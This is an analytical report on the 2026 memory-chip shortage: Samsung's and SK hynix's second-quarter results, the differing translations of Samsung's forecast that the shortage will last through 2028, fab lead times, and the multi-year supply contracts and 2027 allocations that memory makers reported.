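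Samsung also made almost no profit from anything except chips. In The News International's *Samsung sees chip shortage lasting until 2028* (2026), Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, argues that the company was more exposed than ever to memory prices and spending by large cloud companies. In 2023, the phone business partly offset the chip division's losses. If a slump came soon after the summer of 2026, the phone business would first have to recover from its own loss, although cheaper memory would help.

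### SK hynix's results of 29 July

SK hynix reported its results a day before Samsung, and its profit grew for the same reasons. The table compares SK hynix with Samsung's chip division, using figures from SK hynix (2026) and, for the price changes, TrendForce's *Samsung’s DS Unit Delivers 99.7% of Q2 Profit amid Memory Boom* (2026). Amounts are in trillions of won.

| | Samsung's chip division | SK hynix |
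|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter | 81.7 | 52.6 |
| Revenue, second quarter | 127.5 | 79.3 |
| Operating profit, first quarter | 53.7 | 37.6 |
| Operating profit, second quarter | 89.2 | 60.5 |
| Operating profit as a share of revenue, second quarter | 70% | 76% |
| Share of added revenue that became profit | 78% | 86% |
| Rise in average DRAM price | Mid-40s % | 30% |
| Rise in average NAND price | High 60s % | Mid-50s % |

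Samsung's prices rose faster, but SK hynix kept more of its revenue as profit. The comparison is a little unfair to Samsung, because its chip division also includes chip design and contract manufacturing, which probably both still lost money, and because it recorded two quarters' bonuses in one quarter. Im estimated that Samsung's memory business alone had an operating margin of 71%, compared with 80% at Micron, and attributed the difference to the new pay agreement.

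HBM again held down SK hynix's average DRAM price. HBM accounted for 9.4 trillion won of the company's 58.3 trillion in DRAM revenue, or 16%, according to *SK Hynix postQ* (Ansari and Kyal, 2026). At Samsung, HBM's share of DRAM revenue had been about 6% in the first quarter. SK hynix's NAND revenue was 21 trillion won, more than four times as much as a year earlier.

SK hynix's net profit, which also counts interest, tax and gains on investments, was 93.9 trillion won. This is more than its revenue, so most of the difference between net and operating profit must have come from outside its ordinary business. Ansari and Kyal attribute the difference to favourable non-operating items. Operating profit is therefore the better measure of how the memory business did.

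The results still disappointed investors, although the size of the shortfall depends on which forecasts are used. Revenue and operating profit were both about 5% below the forecasts collected by the data provider FnGuide, according to Edaily, a South Korean business news service. Revenue was only 0.8% below the forecasts collected by Visible Alpha. On Visible Alpha's figures, ordinary DRAM was the weak point. Its revenue was 9.7% below expectations even though shipments were slightly above them, so SK hynix must have raised its prices less than analysts had assumed.

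### Why Samsung's shares fell on the day of the record

Samsung's shares rose as much as 8.4% on 30 July, to 226,000 won, after the company published its results and said on the call that it expected the shortage to last through 2028. They closed at 207,000 won, 0.7% lower than the day before, according to Park's *KOSPI ‘Closes Lower Again’… Fails to Reclaim ‘6,000-point’ and ‘700-point’ Levels* (2026). The News International gives the fall as 1.1%. Park's figures fit together better, because a gain of 8.39% to 226,000 won implies a previous close of about 208,500 won, and 207,000 won is 0.72% below that.

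The South Korean market was in the middle of a crash. *'Black Tuesday'* (Lee, 2026) reported that the main index, the KOSPI, fell 10.84% on 28 July. It fell another 6% on 29 July, the day of SK hynix's results. Samsung and SK hynix make up more than half of the index. SK hynix's shares lost 9.6% that day and Samsung's lost 5.2%, according to *South Korea $2 trillion stock rout breaks records* (Hunter, Wee and Lee, 2026). Over July, Samsung's shares fell 21% and SK hynix's fell 35%, though Fortune (2026) notes that Samsung's were still worth more than four times as much as at the start of 2025.

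Investors were worried about how much Samsung and SK hynix planned to spend on new capacity. SK hynix had just said it would raise its investment for the year by about half. Samsung had invested 16.8 trillion won in the second quarter, 5.5 trillion more than in the first. In June the two companies had said that they would build a new chipmaking centre in south-western South Korea, at a joint cost of 800 trillion won (about $554 billion). That much new capacity could cause another glut. Some analysts also doubted that spending on AI would bring an adequate return, and if it didn't, there might not be enough demand for the new fabs' chips.

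The other worry was China. *Samsung posts record $62 billion profit* (Kim, Associated Press, 2026) mentions the strong stock-market debut of CXMT, which drew investors' money and attention just before Samsung reported. There were also reports that a state-owned Chinese company had begun mass-producing immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. If Chinese memory makers could buy these machines at home, foreign export restrictions would limit their growth less.

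The record profit for April to June did little to address either concern, since both were about later years. It was also no surprise, because Samsung had published an estimate on 7 July. Its shares fell 9.6% then, by Im's figures, and the company lost more than $80 billion in market value.

Borrowed money made the falls much larger. Many small investors had bought chip shares with loans, and brokers forcibly sold those shares when their value fell too far. Others held leveraged funds tied to a single company. Such a fund might use $100 of investors' money to hold $200 worth of a share, so that it makes twice the share's daily gain or loss. If the share falls 10%, the fund has $180 worth of shares but only $80 of its investors' money left. To return to two to one, it has to sell $20 worth of shares while the price is falling. On 29 July, the finance minister apologised for having allowed these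 funds without enough thought.

Park's trading figures for 30 July suggest that this pressure contributed more to Samsung's weak close than the forecast did. Across the whole market, small investors sold 1.4 trillion won more in shares than they bought, while foreign investors bought 1.3 trillion won more than they sold, after four days of selling. Ryu Young-ho, an analyst at NH Investment & Securities, told The News International that the call was "one of the more reassuring calls" in some time. Kyal reports that analysts raised their forecasts of Samsung's third-quarter revenue by 2.9%, to 211 trillion won. Samsung's shares later rose along with those of American technology companies, after strong results from Amazon and Microsoft eased some doubts about AI spending.

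## What Samsung said on 30 July about 2027 and 2028

Samsung gave its forecast for 2028 in reply to an analyst's question on its results call. Samsung's *Notice of 2Q 2026 Earnings Release Schedule* (2026) had scheduled the call for 10:00 Korean time on 30 July, which was still the evening of 29 July in the United States. In his prepared remarks, Kim Jaejune said only that the gap between supply and demand would become much wider in the following year. An analyst from KB Securities then asked whether the shortage would continue into 2027 and what Samsung expected further ahead. Kim replied with the warning about 2028 that technology sites were still repeating in early August.

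### "Before 2028" or "through 2028"

According to Stock Alarm's transcript of the English webcast, Kim thought a "significant increase in incremental supply through 2028" was unlikely. He expected the shortage to be more severe in 2027 than in 2026 and to "persist through 2028". He said it was hard to predict what would happen beyond 2029. *Planning to buy a new phone?* (Gangwar, 2026) quotes the sentence about supply in the same words.

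Kim was speaking Korean, however, and the English is an interpreter's translation. Other versions differ on whether significant new supply could arrive during 2028. The table compares the webcast with The Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] Samsung Electronics*, the English edition of Edaily (Cho and Choi (2026), in *SamsungElectronics*), and a Chinese report by 董, in *三星电话会：存储供不应求“明年比今年更紧张*.

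| Version | No significant new supply | The shortage will last |
|---|---|---|
| English webcast | Through 2028 | Through 2028 |
| Cho and Choi | By 2028 | Through 2028 |
| The Asia Business Daily | Before 2028 | Into 2028 as well |
| 董 | Before 2028 | To 2028 |

"Through 2028" is almost certainly right for the supply. The Korean headline of Edaily's *메모리 공급, 수요에 크게 못 미쳐…28년까지 큰 폭 공급확대 기대 어려워* (2026) has *28년까지*, and the ending *까지* normally includes the year it follows, whereas "before 2028" leaves that year out. The two versions with "before" are also weaker evidence. The Chinese transcript is an AI-assisted translation that puts Samsung's revenue at 17.15 trillion won, a tenth of the real figure, and The Asia Business Daily's own headline has the shortage lasting "Through 2028". (Edaily's English edition needs care too. One of its subheadings has the shortage getting worse "Compared to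 27 Years Ago", evidently a garbled reference to 2027.)

A reader of the "before" version could reasonably expect new factories to ease the shortage in January 2028. By Kim's account, that would happen in 2029 at the earliest.

Kim's exact wording about the shortage is less certain. The Investor's *Chipmaker posts record earnings as customers rush for long-term supply deals* quotes Samsung as expecting the shortage to "persist into 2028", and trend.at's *Samsung rechnet bis 2028 mit Chipmangel* (2026), an Austrian news agency report, quotes Kim in German as saying that it would continue in 2028. He may therefore have said that 2028 would also be a year of shortage, without saying that the shortage would last all year. The interpreter's "through" is slightly stronger, but the two are close in practice, because if supply doesn't grow much during 2028, the shortage can end that year only if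 demand weakens.

Headline writers then made the predicted shortage sound shorter. The Austrian report has "continue in 2028" in the quotation but *bis 2028*, "until 2028", in the headline. Reuters wrote that shortages would "extend into 2028", but the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Samsung Sees Chip Shortage Extending To 2028, Touts Long-Term Supply Deals* (2026) changes "into" to "to". In Korean, 조 (2026), in *[컨콜] 삼성전자 "메모리 공급 부족 2028년까지 지속…2027년 더 심화*, used *2028년까지* at 10:43, while the call was still under way. A translator can turn that into "through 2028" or, less accurately, "until 2028". By 3 August, TechRadar had repeated the 30 July forecast in Amir's *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028* (2026), which also softened "will" to "could".

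TweakTown's *Memory shortages will get only worse in 2027 and 2028, warns Samsung* overstates Kim's forecast. He predicted that the shortage would worsen in 2027 and continue in 2028, but he did not say that 2028 would be worse than 2027. The article also omits the word "significant" from his sentence about supply, which makes him appear to expect no increase at all. Memory makers were increasing output throughout 2026 and planned to continue.

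### How long a new fab takes

Kim's argument about supply is based on how long it takes to go from building a fab to producing wafers. The interpreter said more than three years, but The Asia Business Daily and The Investor both reported more than three and a half, so the interpreter probably left out the half.

With Kim's lead time of three and a half years, a fab begun on the day of the call would produce its first wafers at the start of 2030. To produce any by the end of 2028, a fab had to be under construction by mid-2025. Samsung's chip division was then earning 0.4 trillion won a quarter, and in September 2025 TrendForce still expected prices to fall in early 2026. If Kim's lead time is right, memory makers had to decide on the new fabs that could help in 2028 before most of them knew there would be a shortage.

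Other projects suggest his figure is realistic or a little short. Micron's first fab in Idaho needs about four and a half years from the start of work to its first wafers. On the same call, Samsung said it would begin a second fab at Taylor, Texas, by the end of 2026 and aim for mass production by 2030. The Taylor fabs make chips for other companies rather than memory, but the construction problem is similar.

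The lead time applies to a fab built from bare ground, though. A company can add production much faster if it has an unfinished building, or a finished one with room for more machines, as several projects in the table do. The start dates and Micron's output dates come from company announcements. The output dates for Samsung and for SK hynix's Cheongju site are less certain and come from two posts on the hardware blog Borecraft, *Samsung’s P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch* (2026) and *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*.

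| Project | Start of construction | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung P4, Pyeongtaek | Building already in use | New lines give priority to HBM through 2027 |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek, first line | Resumed in late 2025 | Late 2028 |
| SK hynix, Cheongju | 2024 | 2027–2028 |
| SK hynix, Yongin, first fab | Early 2025 | Building due for completion in 2027 |
| Micron, Idaho, first fab | About 2023 | First wafers mid-2027, meaningful output in 2028 |
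| Micron, Idaho, second fab | 2026 | Operational by the end of 2028 |
| Micron, New York | 2026 | 2030 and later |

Additional memory supply in 2027 will come from P4, Cheongju and whatever extra output the makers can get from their older fabs. Much of P4's new capacity will go to HBM, which yields only about a third as many bits per wafer as ordinary DRAM. The first wafers from Idaho will come too late to add much supply that year.

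More supply arrives in 2028, with Idaho in real production and the first Yongin fab likely to be starting up. Samsung's P5 is the largest of these projects but probably comes too late to affect supply much that year. A wafer spends months in processing, so a line that begins mass production in late 2028 sells most of its first chips in 2029. Borecraft's two posts give somewhat different dates for P5. The earlier post has it increasing output in 2027 to 2028, while the later one, which cites the Seoul Economic Daily, puts the first line in late 2028.

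The largest additions come after that. Samsung plans to build two identical lines at P5 at a cost of more than 160 trillion won, with a combined capacity of about 600,000 wafers a month for HBM, ordinary DRAM, NAND and contract manufacturing. Samsung expects that customers will not need to approve the second line separately, because it copies the first. Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026), published in June, calls for investing about 2,100 trillion won in chips in South Korea between 2026 and 2040, partly in a new cluster at Yongin. That averages 140 trillion won a year, more than twice the chip division's rate of investment in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the spending must therefore come too late to affect 2028.

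### How much more memory existing fabs can make

Makers can also produce more memory without new buildings, by putting more machines into existing cleanrooms or fitting more bits on each wafer. Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more bits in 2026 than in 2025, although almost no new fabs had opened. Two more years of growth at that rate would raise output in 2028 to about 44% above the 2026 level (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). Gangwar also mentions a report that Samsung was trying to raise its memory output by almost 15%, partly for Apple.

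Growth of 44% in two years would be significant in most industries, so Kim must have meant either that supply would not grow enough to meet demand or that its growth would not speed up. The interpreter's phrase "increase in incremental supply" could mean the second, since incremental supply is the amount added each year. But Edaily's Korean headline refers simply to a large expansion of supply, so the phrase is probably a clumsy translation. Either way, the forecast depends on demand as much as on construction times.

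It is doubtful that output can keep growing by 20% a year. In February 2026, Jukan Choi, an analyst who posts on X, cited figures from the industry association SEMI projecting that DRAM production capacity would grow by 4.8% a year through 2030, according to Tom's Guide's *Someone asked me today how long the DRAM supply shortage would last*. If that refers to wafers, as capacity figures usually do, each wafer would have to yield nearly 15% more bits every year for output to grow by 20%.

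Samsung had planned to start trial production of its next generation of DRAM, called 1d, in early 2026. Borecraft's blog post *Samsung pushes its next DRAM node out to 2027* reports that the company now aims for pilot output at the end of 2027 and volume production later. It attributes the delay to low yields and a poor return on the cost, and adds that Samsung has a reason to stay with older processes while they are so profitable. According to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*, Samsung said in October that the chips in the next two generations of HBM, HBM4E and HBM5, would be larger and need more layers of metal wiring. Each wafer that Samsung moves to HBM would then reduce the supply of ordinary DRAM even more than before.

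Kim's forecast of limited supply also depends partly on Samsung's own decisions. He told analysts that the company would build cleanrooms first and install the machines later, "flexibly depending on changes in demand conditions". This lets Samsung add capacity sooner when demand rises, because equipping a finished cleanroom takes far less time than building one. It also lets Samsung leave a cleanroom partly empty if prices start to fall. Kim called this "disciplined supply management", and a company of Samsung's size has good reason to avoid a surplus.

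Im expects much more new capacity than Kim's answer suggests. In July, Im kept his view that the memory market would turn down in 2029 because of "sharp 2027 and 2028 capacity adds". The two men disagree less than it seems, because capacity installed in the second half of 2028 produces most of its chips in 2029, the first year that Kim's forecast does not cover. Im also expected the shortage to continue in the near term because supply was growing so little in 2026.

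### Demand carried over from 2026

Another reason Kim expected the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 was that customers who could not get all the memory they wanted in 2026 would still want it in 2027, on top of that year's needs. He based this on the requests Samsung was receiving.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the effect. New demand is what customers want for that year's needs alone. New demand and output both grow by 20 units in 2027, and output grows faster in 2028.

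| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New demand | 120 | 140 | 150 |
| Output | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Gap if no unmet demand carries over | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Gap if half of it carries over | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Gap if all of it carries over | 20 | 40 | 50 |

If all the unmet demand carries over, customers in 2027 want 160 units, 140 in new demand and 20 left from the year before. Output is 120, so the gap doubles to 40. It widens to 50 in 2028, although output has almost caught up with new demand. If nothing carries over, the gap stays at 20 in 2027 and halves in 2028. Kim's forecast that 2027 would be worse and that the shortage would continue in 2028 looks most like the middle case, but all three cases have the same supply and new demand.

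How much demand carries over depends on the customer. A cloud company with a half-equipped data centre and customers waiting will probably still want the missing memory a year later. But someone who bought a phone with 8 GB of memory because the 12 GB model had become too expensive will not buy the other 4 GB later, and someone who put off buying a phone may keep the old one for years. Kim said that demand for phone and PC memory was weakening as device makers raised their prices, though he thought extra demand from servers more than made up for it.

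Even in data centres, some demand may be delayed a year without increasing the next year's total. If a shortage of electricity or construction workers limits how many data centres can open in 2027, one delayed from 2026 may take the place of another, which then opens in 2028. The whole backlog would add to the next year's orders only if memory were the main bottleneck.

The carry-over argument is probably sound for 2027 because servers account for so much of the growth in demand. It is weaker for 2028, since companies will have had two years by then to cancel projects, find other suppliers or make their software use less memory.

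### AI agents and ordinary servers

Kim attributed the growth in demand to AI agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots. He said they were causing an unprecedented rise in demand for general-purpose servers as well as AI servers. This is plausible because agents also give ordinary processors more work, such as searching files and running programs.

Samsung's sales fit this account. Kim expected SSDs for servers to make up more than 60% of the company's NAND sales in 2026, over 20 percentage points more than in 2025. Some of those drives go into ordinary servers and others into storage servers that hold KV caches. Part of the increase may have come from phone and PC makers buying less, which would raise the server share even if server sales didn't grow. But Samsung was shipping a record number of NAND bits, so server sales must have grown a good deal.

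Kim described the growth in tokens as exponential but gave no figures for it or for the amount of memory each token requires, which can fall as software and hardware improve. If agents produced three times as many tokens as a year earlier, but each gigabyte of memory could support twice as many, the need for memory would rise by 50% rather than 200%. Ordinary efficiency improvements of this kind can't be ruled out over the roughly two and a half years the forecast covers. They could also make agents cheaper and so increase their use.

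### AI developers asking Samsung directly

Kim's last piece of evidence was that companies developing the most advanced AI models had begun to ask Samsung for memory themselves. He said these developers usually rent computing power from the largest cloud companies but couldn't get enough, so they turned to neoclouds, smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI servers. The neoclouds placed large orders with server manufacturers, which then asked Samsung for more memory. Because memory was also limiting how fast the cloud companies and neoclouds could expand, the AI developers went directly to Samsung. According to Kim, they shared their medium- to long-term forecasts and asked for supply over several years.

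This is good evidence that AI developers regard memory as a bottleneck, but less convincing evidence of additional demand, because Samsung can receive several requests for the same memory. An AI developer that wants one large group of servers may ask a cloud company and two neoclouds for it. Each of them may approach a server manufacturer, which then asks Samsung about memory, and the developer also asks Samsung directly. If Samsung added up all these requests, it would count far more memory than anyone intended to install.

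Samsung presumably tries to correct for this, and a direct forecast from the developer may help it recognise duplicates. Kim said the company prioritised customers who could guarantee their future demand, but he did not say how much of the forecast demand came from them or whether the figures excluded overlapping requests.

### Orders that disappear

The most serious objection to a forecast based on orders is that buyers order more than they need in a shortage, and have to inflate their orders further as it worsens. A buyer that needs 100 units will order 150 if it expects to receive two-thirds of its order, and 200 if it expects half. The unmet part of its order then rises from 50 units to 100, although its needs haven't changed. Buyers can also place the same order with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, then cancel the other two when one delivers.

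On the April call, Samsung said it was meeting a smaller share of customers' demand than ever before, according to Digital Today reporter Seok. Either a severe shortage or exaggerated orders would produce a record low share. Tom's Guide reported in February that companies including Dell and Asus had been hoarding memory. Once such companies decide they have enough, their orders will drop, as device makers' orders did in 2022.

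If half of the unmet demand in the invented example was never real, the gap follows the middle row of the table instead of the bottom one and is 25 units in 2028 instead of 50. The gap could be even smaller, because the middle row assumes that the new orders in 2027 and 2028 are genuine.

Kim did not mention exaggerated orders when he gave the forecast. He came closest to addressing them when he described Samsung's multi-year contracts, which discourage customers from exaggerating because they are binding and require large deposits. Samsung had already received about a quarter of the agreed deposits.

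The contracts answer only part of the objection, because the deposits are better evidence that the shortage will last than of how large it is. Large companies would hardly accept minimum prices and pay in advance for years of supply if they thought memory would soon be plentiful. But the size of the shortage depends on the requests that Samsung can't fill, and buyers have paid no deposits on those. Kim expected the contracts to cover 60–70% of Samsung's planned capacity once the company had concluded the deals then under negotiation. Firm orders for 70% of capacity show that Samsung will have no trouble selling that much, but not that customers want 120% or 150% of what it can make.

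Genuine demand can also disappear if prices get too high. After the results, Morningstar's *Samsung* noted that device makers were struggling to pass on the cost of memory, as the loss in Samsung's own phone business showed, and predicted growing resistance in future price negotiations. It also lowered its estimate of how high memory prices would go. A phone maker that cancels a cheap model because DRAM costs too much needed that memory when it ordered it, but may not need it in 2027.

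## How the output of 2027 was booked by August

In April, Samsung had announced its first binding multi-year contracts without naming the customers or the terms. On 30 July, Kim Jaejune told analysts that the company had finished agreements with the world's five largest data-centre customers and was close to signing with five more large buyers of memory for AI. Five days later, the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes reported that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had no DRAM left to sell for 2027. This claim was much broader than Samsung's, because it could include buyers who had secured a share of one year's output without signing up for five years.

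### The terms of Samsung's contracts

Each contract runs for five years, and once a year the two sides can agree to add another, according to Stock Alarm's transcript of the call. A contract that starts in mid-2026 ends in mid-2031, or in mid-2032 with the first extension. Without that extension, it still has four years left after its first year. Kim said it takes more than three years to go from starting a fab to producing wafers, or more than three and a half according to Korean news reports, so Samsung can start a fab knowing that some customers will probably still have to buy from it when it opens. But if the fab takes three and a half years, the commitment covers only the first six to eighteen months of production, and a fab has to earn money for much longer.

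Samsung did not identify the customers, Reuters reported in Deccan Chronicle. Money Today's *Samsung Electronics Accumulates 168 Trillion Won in Cash…Memory Leads, Foundry Revives* (2026) names Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the five but gives no source. All three are among the largest data-centre operators, so the names may be a reasonable guess.

Samsung had originally planned to commit 60–70% of its capacity to multi-year contracts and keep the rest for other customers. Kim expected to reach that share "easily" once the company had signed the pending deals, so Samsung had not yet reached it. The headline of Money Today's *Samsung Electronics Finalizes Long-Term Contracts with Five Big Tech Companies* (2026) therefore prematurely announced that Samsung had secured at least 70% for five years. The percentage refers to the capacity in Samsung's medium- to long-term plan, and Kim gave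 no separate figure for 2027.

The share could still go above 70%. Kim said that almost all major customers wanted multi-year supply, including some that already had contracts but were asking for more. Kim added that this demand was making it harder to reserve capacity for other customers. Samsung was considering further contracts alongside possible capacity expansions.

### A quarter of the deposits

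The contracts require customers to pay a substantial sum in advance and leave it with Samsung for the whole term. Kim said Samsung had already received a quarter of these payments. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급 부족 2028년까지"…5대 빅테크와 5년 계약*, reports instead that the advance payments amounted to about 25% of the contract volume. That is almost certainly a mistake, because the webcast transcript, 董's Chinese version and both Money Today articles all give the figure as a quarter of the agreed payments.

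The difference is large. If the contracts were worth 400 trillion won and required deposits of 20%, or 80 trillion (both figures are invented), a quarter of the deposits would be 20 trillion won, while a quarter of the contracts' value would be 100 trillion. Samsung would not disclose the real amount, citing confidentiality agreements with customers. Its cash rose by 48 trillion won during the second quarter, Money Today reports, but it also made a net profit of 71.6 trillion in those three months, so the increase is weak evidence of the deposits' size.

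Micron has disclosed more about its own contracts. In June, it had signed 16 and expected them to bring in $22 billion in deposits and other financial guarantees, according to its earnings call transcript, *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). Fourteen of them committed customers to pay about $100 billion in total, even at the lowest volumes and prices allowed. The deposits and guarantees therefore equal roughly a fifth of the minimum revenue. If the ratio is similar for Samsung, it had received about 5% of the minimum value of its contracts by the end of July.

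About $18 billion of Micron's total was to be in cash and the rest in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. Micron said only that it expected to receive the money, with more of the deposits arriving in the following quarter, although Fortune (2026) writes that it had already collected it. Micron will pay the cash back towards the second half of the contracts' terms, so the deposit is more like a loan from the customer than a first instalment on the memory.

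### Price floors and ceilings

For mainstream memory, Samsung's contracts set a minimum price. Kim said it was high enough to protect the company's future investments if market prices fell. Otherwise, pricing varies by customer and product. Kim did not mention a maximum price, though Im writes that long-term contracts include price bands, which have upper and lower limits.

Micron's largest contracts work this way. For existing products, the ceiling is the market price in the second quarter of 2026, and the floor stays in place for the whole term. The table shows the effect with an invented ceiling of $100 and floor of $60.

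| Market price | Price under the contract | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $140 | $100 | Buyer saves $40 |
| $100 | $100 | None |
| $80 | $80 | None |
| $40 | $60 | Buyer pays $20 extra |

Micron said that at the floor price, its gross margin (the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs) would be well above that of the best quarter in any earlier boom. The ceiling doesn't cover new types of memory, for which Micron and its buyers will negotiate a higher price. Some of Micron's smaller contracts have fixed prices or follow the market. Once it has signed all the contracts it plans, Micron expects them to provide at least half of its revenue, and expects about 40% of its revenue to come from memory with a fixed price or a ceiling close to the level of spring 2026.

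SK hynix, which described its terms on 29 July, also usually signs five-year contracts. Customers must commit to buying set volumes and pay deposits, Money Today (2026) reported. The company has no single pricing formula and would not say how much of its sales the contracts cover, according to Song and Choi (2026) in *LTA Contracts Typically Last 5 Years*.

Memory makers give up some profit in a boom in exchange for protection in a slump. Im expects price increases to taper off as the companies sign more contracts. (Im puts the average contract at three years, well below the five that all three companies describe as typical, perhaps because older, shorter agreements bring the average down.) Buyers get a more reliable supply and, where there is a ceiling, some protection from further price increases. But if AI spending falls, a cloud company may have to pay the floor price for memory it no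 longer needs, while a competitor that never signed buys the same chips for less.

### Whether the contracts would hold in a slump

Micron's contracts are take-or-pay agreements, which require the customer to pay for the agreed volume even if it doesn't take delivery. Customers who leave a contract lose their deposits, Fortune reports. The deposit alone would keep a buyer in the contract only as long as losing it cost more than staying.

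Suppose a buyer still has to purchase 100 units at a floor price of $60, or $6,000 in total, and has paid a 22% deposit of $1,320. If the market price falls to $50, honouring the contract costs $1,000 more than buying elsewhere, which is less than the deposit. If the price falls to $40, honouring it costs $2,000 more, so giving up the deposit is cheaper. The buyer is better off leaving once the market price is more than 22% below the floor.

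The memory maker could then sue for the rest of the money, though it might hesitate to sue one of its largest customers. The customer might also be reluctant to break with one of only three big suppliers. Samsung faces a greater danger because most of its contract customers are spending on AI. If AI investment fell sharply, several would want to renegotiate at once, and Samsung would have few other buyers for so much server memory.

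Earlier long-term agreements seem to have been weaker. Micron told investors in its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) that its new contracts differed from the old ones and contained "specific commitments" over several years. In April, SK hynix was considering "structural alternatives in a new format", according to Digital Today (2026). Neither company would have had much reason to change the format if the old one had worked well in 2022 and 2023.

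The losses of Samsung's chip division in 2023 also suggest that the company's earlier agreements gave it little protection. Even when customers keep to an agreement, the supplier can lose money on every chip if the agreement fixes the volume but leaves the price open. The new price floors address this directly, and the deposits give customers a reason to stay. Memory prices have not fallen since the three companies began signing these contracts, so it is too early to know whether either will be enough.

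### The DigiTimes report of 4 August

The headlines of early August came from Han's (2026) DigiTimes article, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*. Han cited unnamed people in the industry and wrote in the opening sentence that memory makers had completed "much of" their negotiations over 2027 capacity, which is a more cautious claim than the headline.

*报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄* (鲍, 2026) summarised the DigiTimes report in Chinese the same day. According to this summary, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had allocated all their DRAM and HBM capacity for 2027. Samsung, Micron and the American flash maker SanDisk had also sold all their 2027 NAND, while SK hynix and the Japanese company Kioxia expected to finish allocating theirs by the end of August.

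DigiTimes's sources said that each memory maker decided internally how much to give each customer, then told the customer. Large companies with three- to five-year contracts received allocations. So did small and medium-sized buyers that had received memory in 2026, though the makers might not want to offer them long contracts. Many buyers had paid deposits. Final prices would be set closer to delivery. The sources expected prices to rise more slowly in 2027 than in 2026, when they had multiplied.

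Some companies did not know that July and August were the decisive months. One source said those that did know kept quiet because more buyers would mean less for each. This gives the sources a believable reason to stay anonymous, but it also makes their account hard to check. A buyer or distributor knows its own allocation and hears about others, but is unlikely to see the complete order books of three competing manufacturers.

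In January, TrendForce (2026) cited a Taiwanese newspaper report that the industry had nearly sold out its 2026 capacity and might settle contracts for 2027 as early as the first quarter. That timing proved too early, but Seok reported that Samsung was taking orders for 2027 by 30 April.

The DigiTimes story then spread through technology sites, most of which added little evidence of their own:

| Site | How it described 2027 | What it added |
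|---|---|---|
| TweakTown's *Memory capacity for all of 2027 has reportedly been booked and sold* (2026) | All DRAM and HBM sold | Much tighter supply for PCs, laptops and phones |
| iClarified's *Global DRAM Production Sold Out Through 2027 as AI Demand Tightens Supply* (2026) | Global production sold out | Emphasis on the whole electronics industry |
| it-daily's *Memory Supply Tightens* | All capacity allocated | A note that DigiTimes named neither its sources nor the buyers |
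| PCGamesN's *RAM prices will stay high* | All production slots sold | A warning that any new capacity would probably go to HBM first |
| Notebookcheck | "Nearly all" capacity negotiated | Comments from memory vendors |

iClarified's "global" is too broad, since the claim about DRAM concerned only the three largest companies and not CXMT or other smaller makers.

### Adata's confirmation

The only named person to confirm the story was Simon Chen (陈立白), chairman of Adata, a Taiwanese company that buys memory chips and builds them into modules and SSDs. According to 鲍, he said that the three makers had long since sold out their 2027 capacity and that HBM and AI servers would take about 70% of DRAM capacity. Notebookcheck writes that he had "previously" given the 70% figure, so at least part of what he said predates the DigiTimes article.

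Chen is well placed to know what the manufacturers are offering module makers. He also has a reason to talk about scarcity, because a company with memory in its warehouse benefits when customers expect prices to rise. His statement makes DigiTimes's report more credible, but it is only partly independent of that report, because Adata may have heard much the same things from the same suppliers as DigiTimes's sources did.

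### Allocated capacity and binding sales

An allocation may come with a binding contract, with a deposit but no long-term contract, or with neither, so output described as "sold" may not carry an obligation to pay. DigiTimes's sources said that the makers and their customers had also yet to settle many of the prices.

What the three companies themselves disclosed fits an almost complete allocation much better than a complete sale.

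| Company and date | HBM for 2027 | Memory under contract |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, June | No figure | 16 multi-year contracts, covering about 20% of DRAM and a third of NAND volume from 2026 to 2030 |
| SK hynix, 29 July | Still in talks | Multi-year contracts with about ten customers |
| Samsung, 30 July | Some agreements signed | 60–70% of planned capacity once it signs five more contracts |
| Micron, 30 September | Most supply under agreement | Customers committed to over 75% of 2027 output |

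SK hynix told analysts on 29 July that its talks on HBM supply for 2027 were going smoothly, according to Money Today (2026). If it was still negotiating six days before the DigiTimes report, it probably had not sold all its HBM by then, unless it finished the talks within the week. However, The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion* reports that it had concluded multi-year agreements with about ten customers. Samsung did not say until October that its own 2027 HBM was sold out.

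Micron's September figure is the most useful check because it covers all the company's output for a single year. Customers had committed to more than 75% of what Micron would produce in 2027, according to the Chinese news site that published 董's account of the Samsung call. Up to a quarter of that output therefore had no firm commitment eight weeks after DigiTimes described the year as fully allocated. But Micron also said that most of its talks with customers were now about 2028, so it had probably decided who would get the remaining memory, even if those buyers had not yet promised to take it.

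Micron's 20% figure from June counts only multi-year contracts and averages them over five years, while its 75% figure from September covers one year and presumably includes shorter agreements. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that customers rushed to sign over the summer. The number of multi-year contracts did rise, from 16 to 26, and their minimum value rose from about $100 billion to $150 billion. Deposits and guarantees rose from $22 billion to $32 billion, remaining at roughly a fifth of the minimum value.

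Agreeing on HBM supply a year ahead also had a precedent, since Micron had done so for 2026. The claim about ordinary DRAM was the unusual part of the August report.

Some very large deals were even further from firm orders. In late July, Nvidia announced a multi-year agreement for memory from SK hynix with a potential value of up to $500 billion, according to TrendForce (2026). That maximum is about nine times SK hynix's second-quarter revenue, but "potential" and "up to" leave open how much Nvidia has to buy. Samsung planned to work with the chip designer Broadcom on memory and contract manufacturing worth more than $200 billion through 2030, Money Today reports. Neither figure shows how much memory the buyer has committed to take in 2027.

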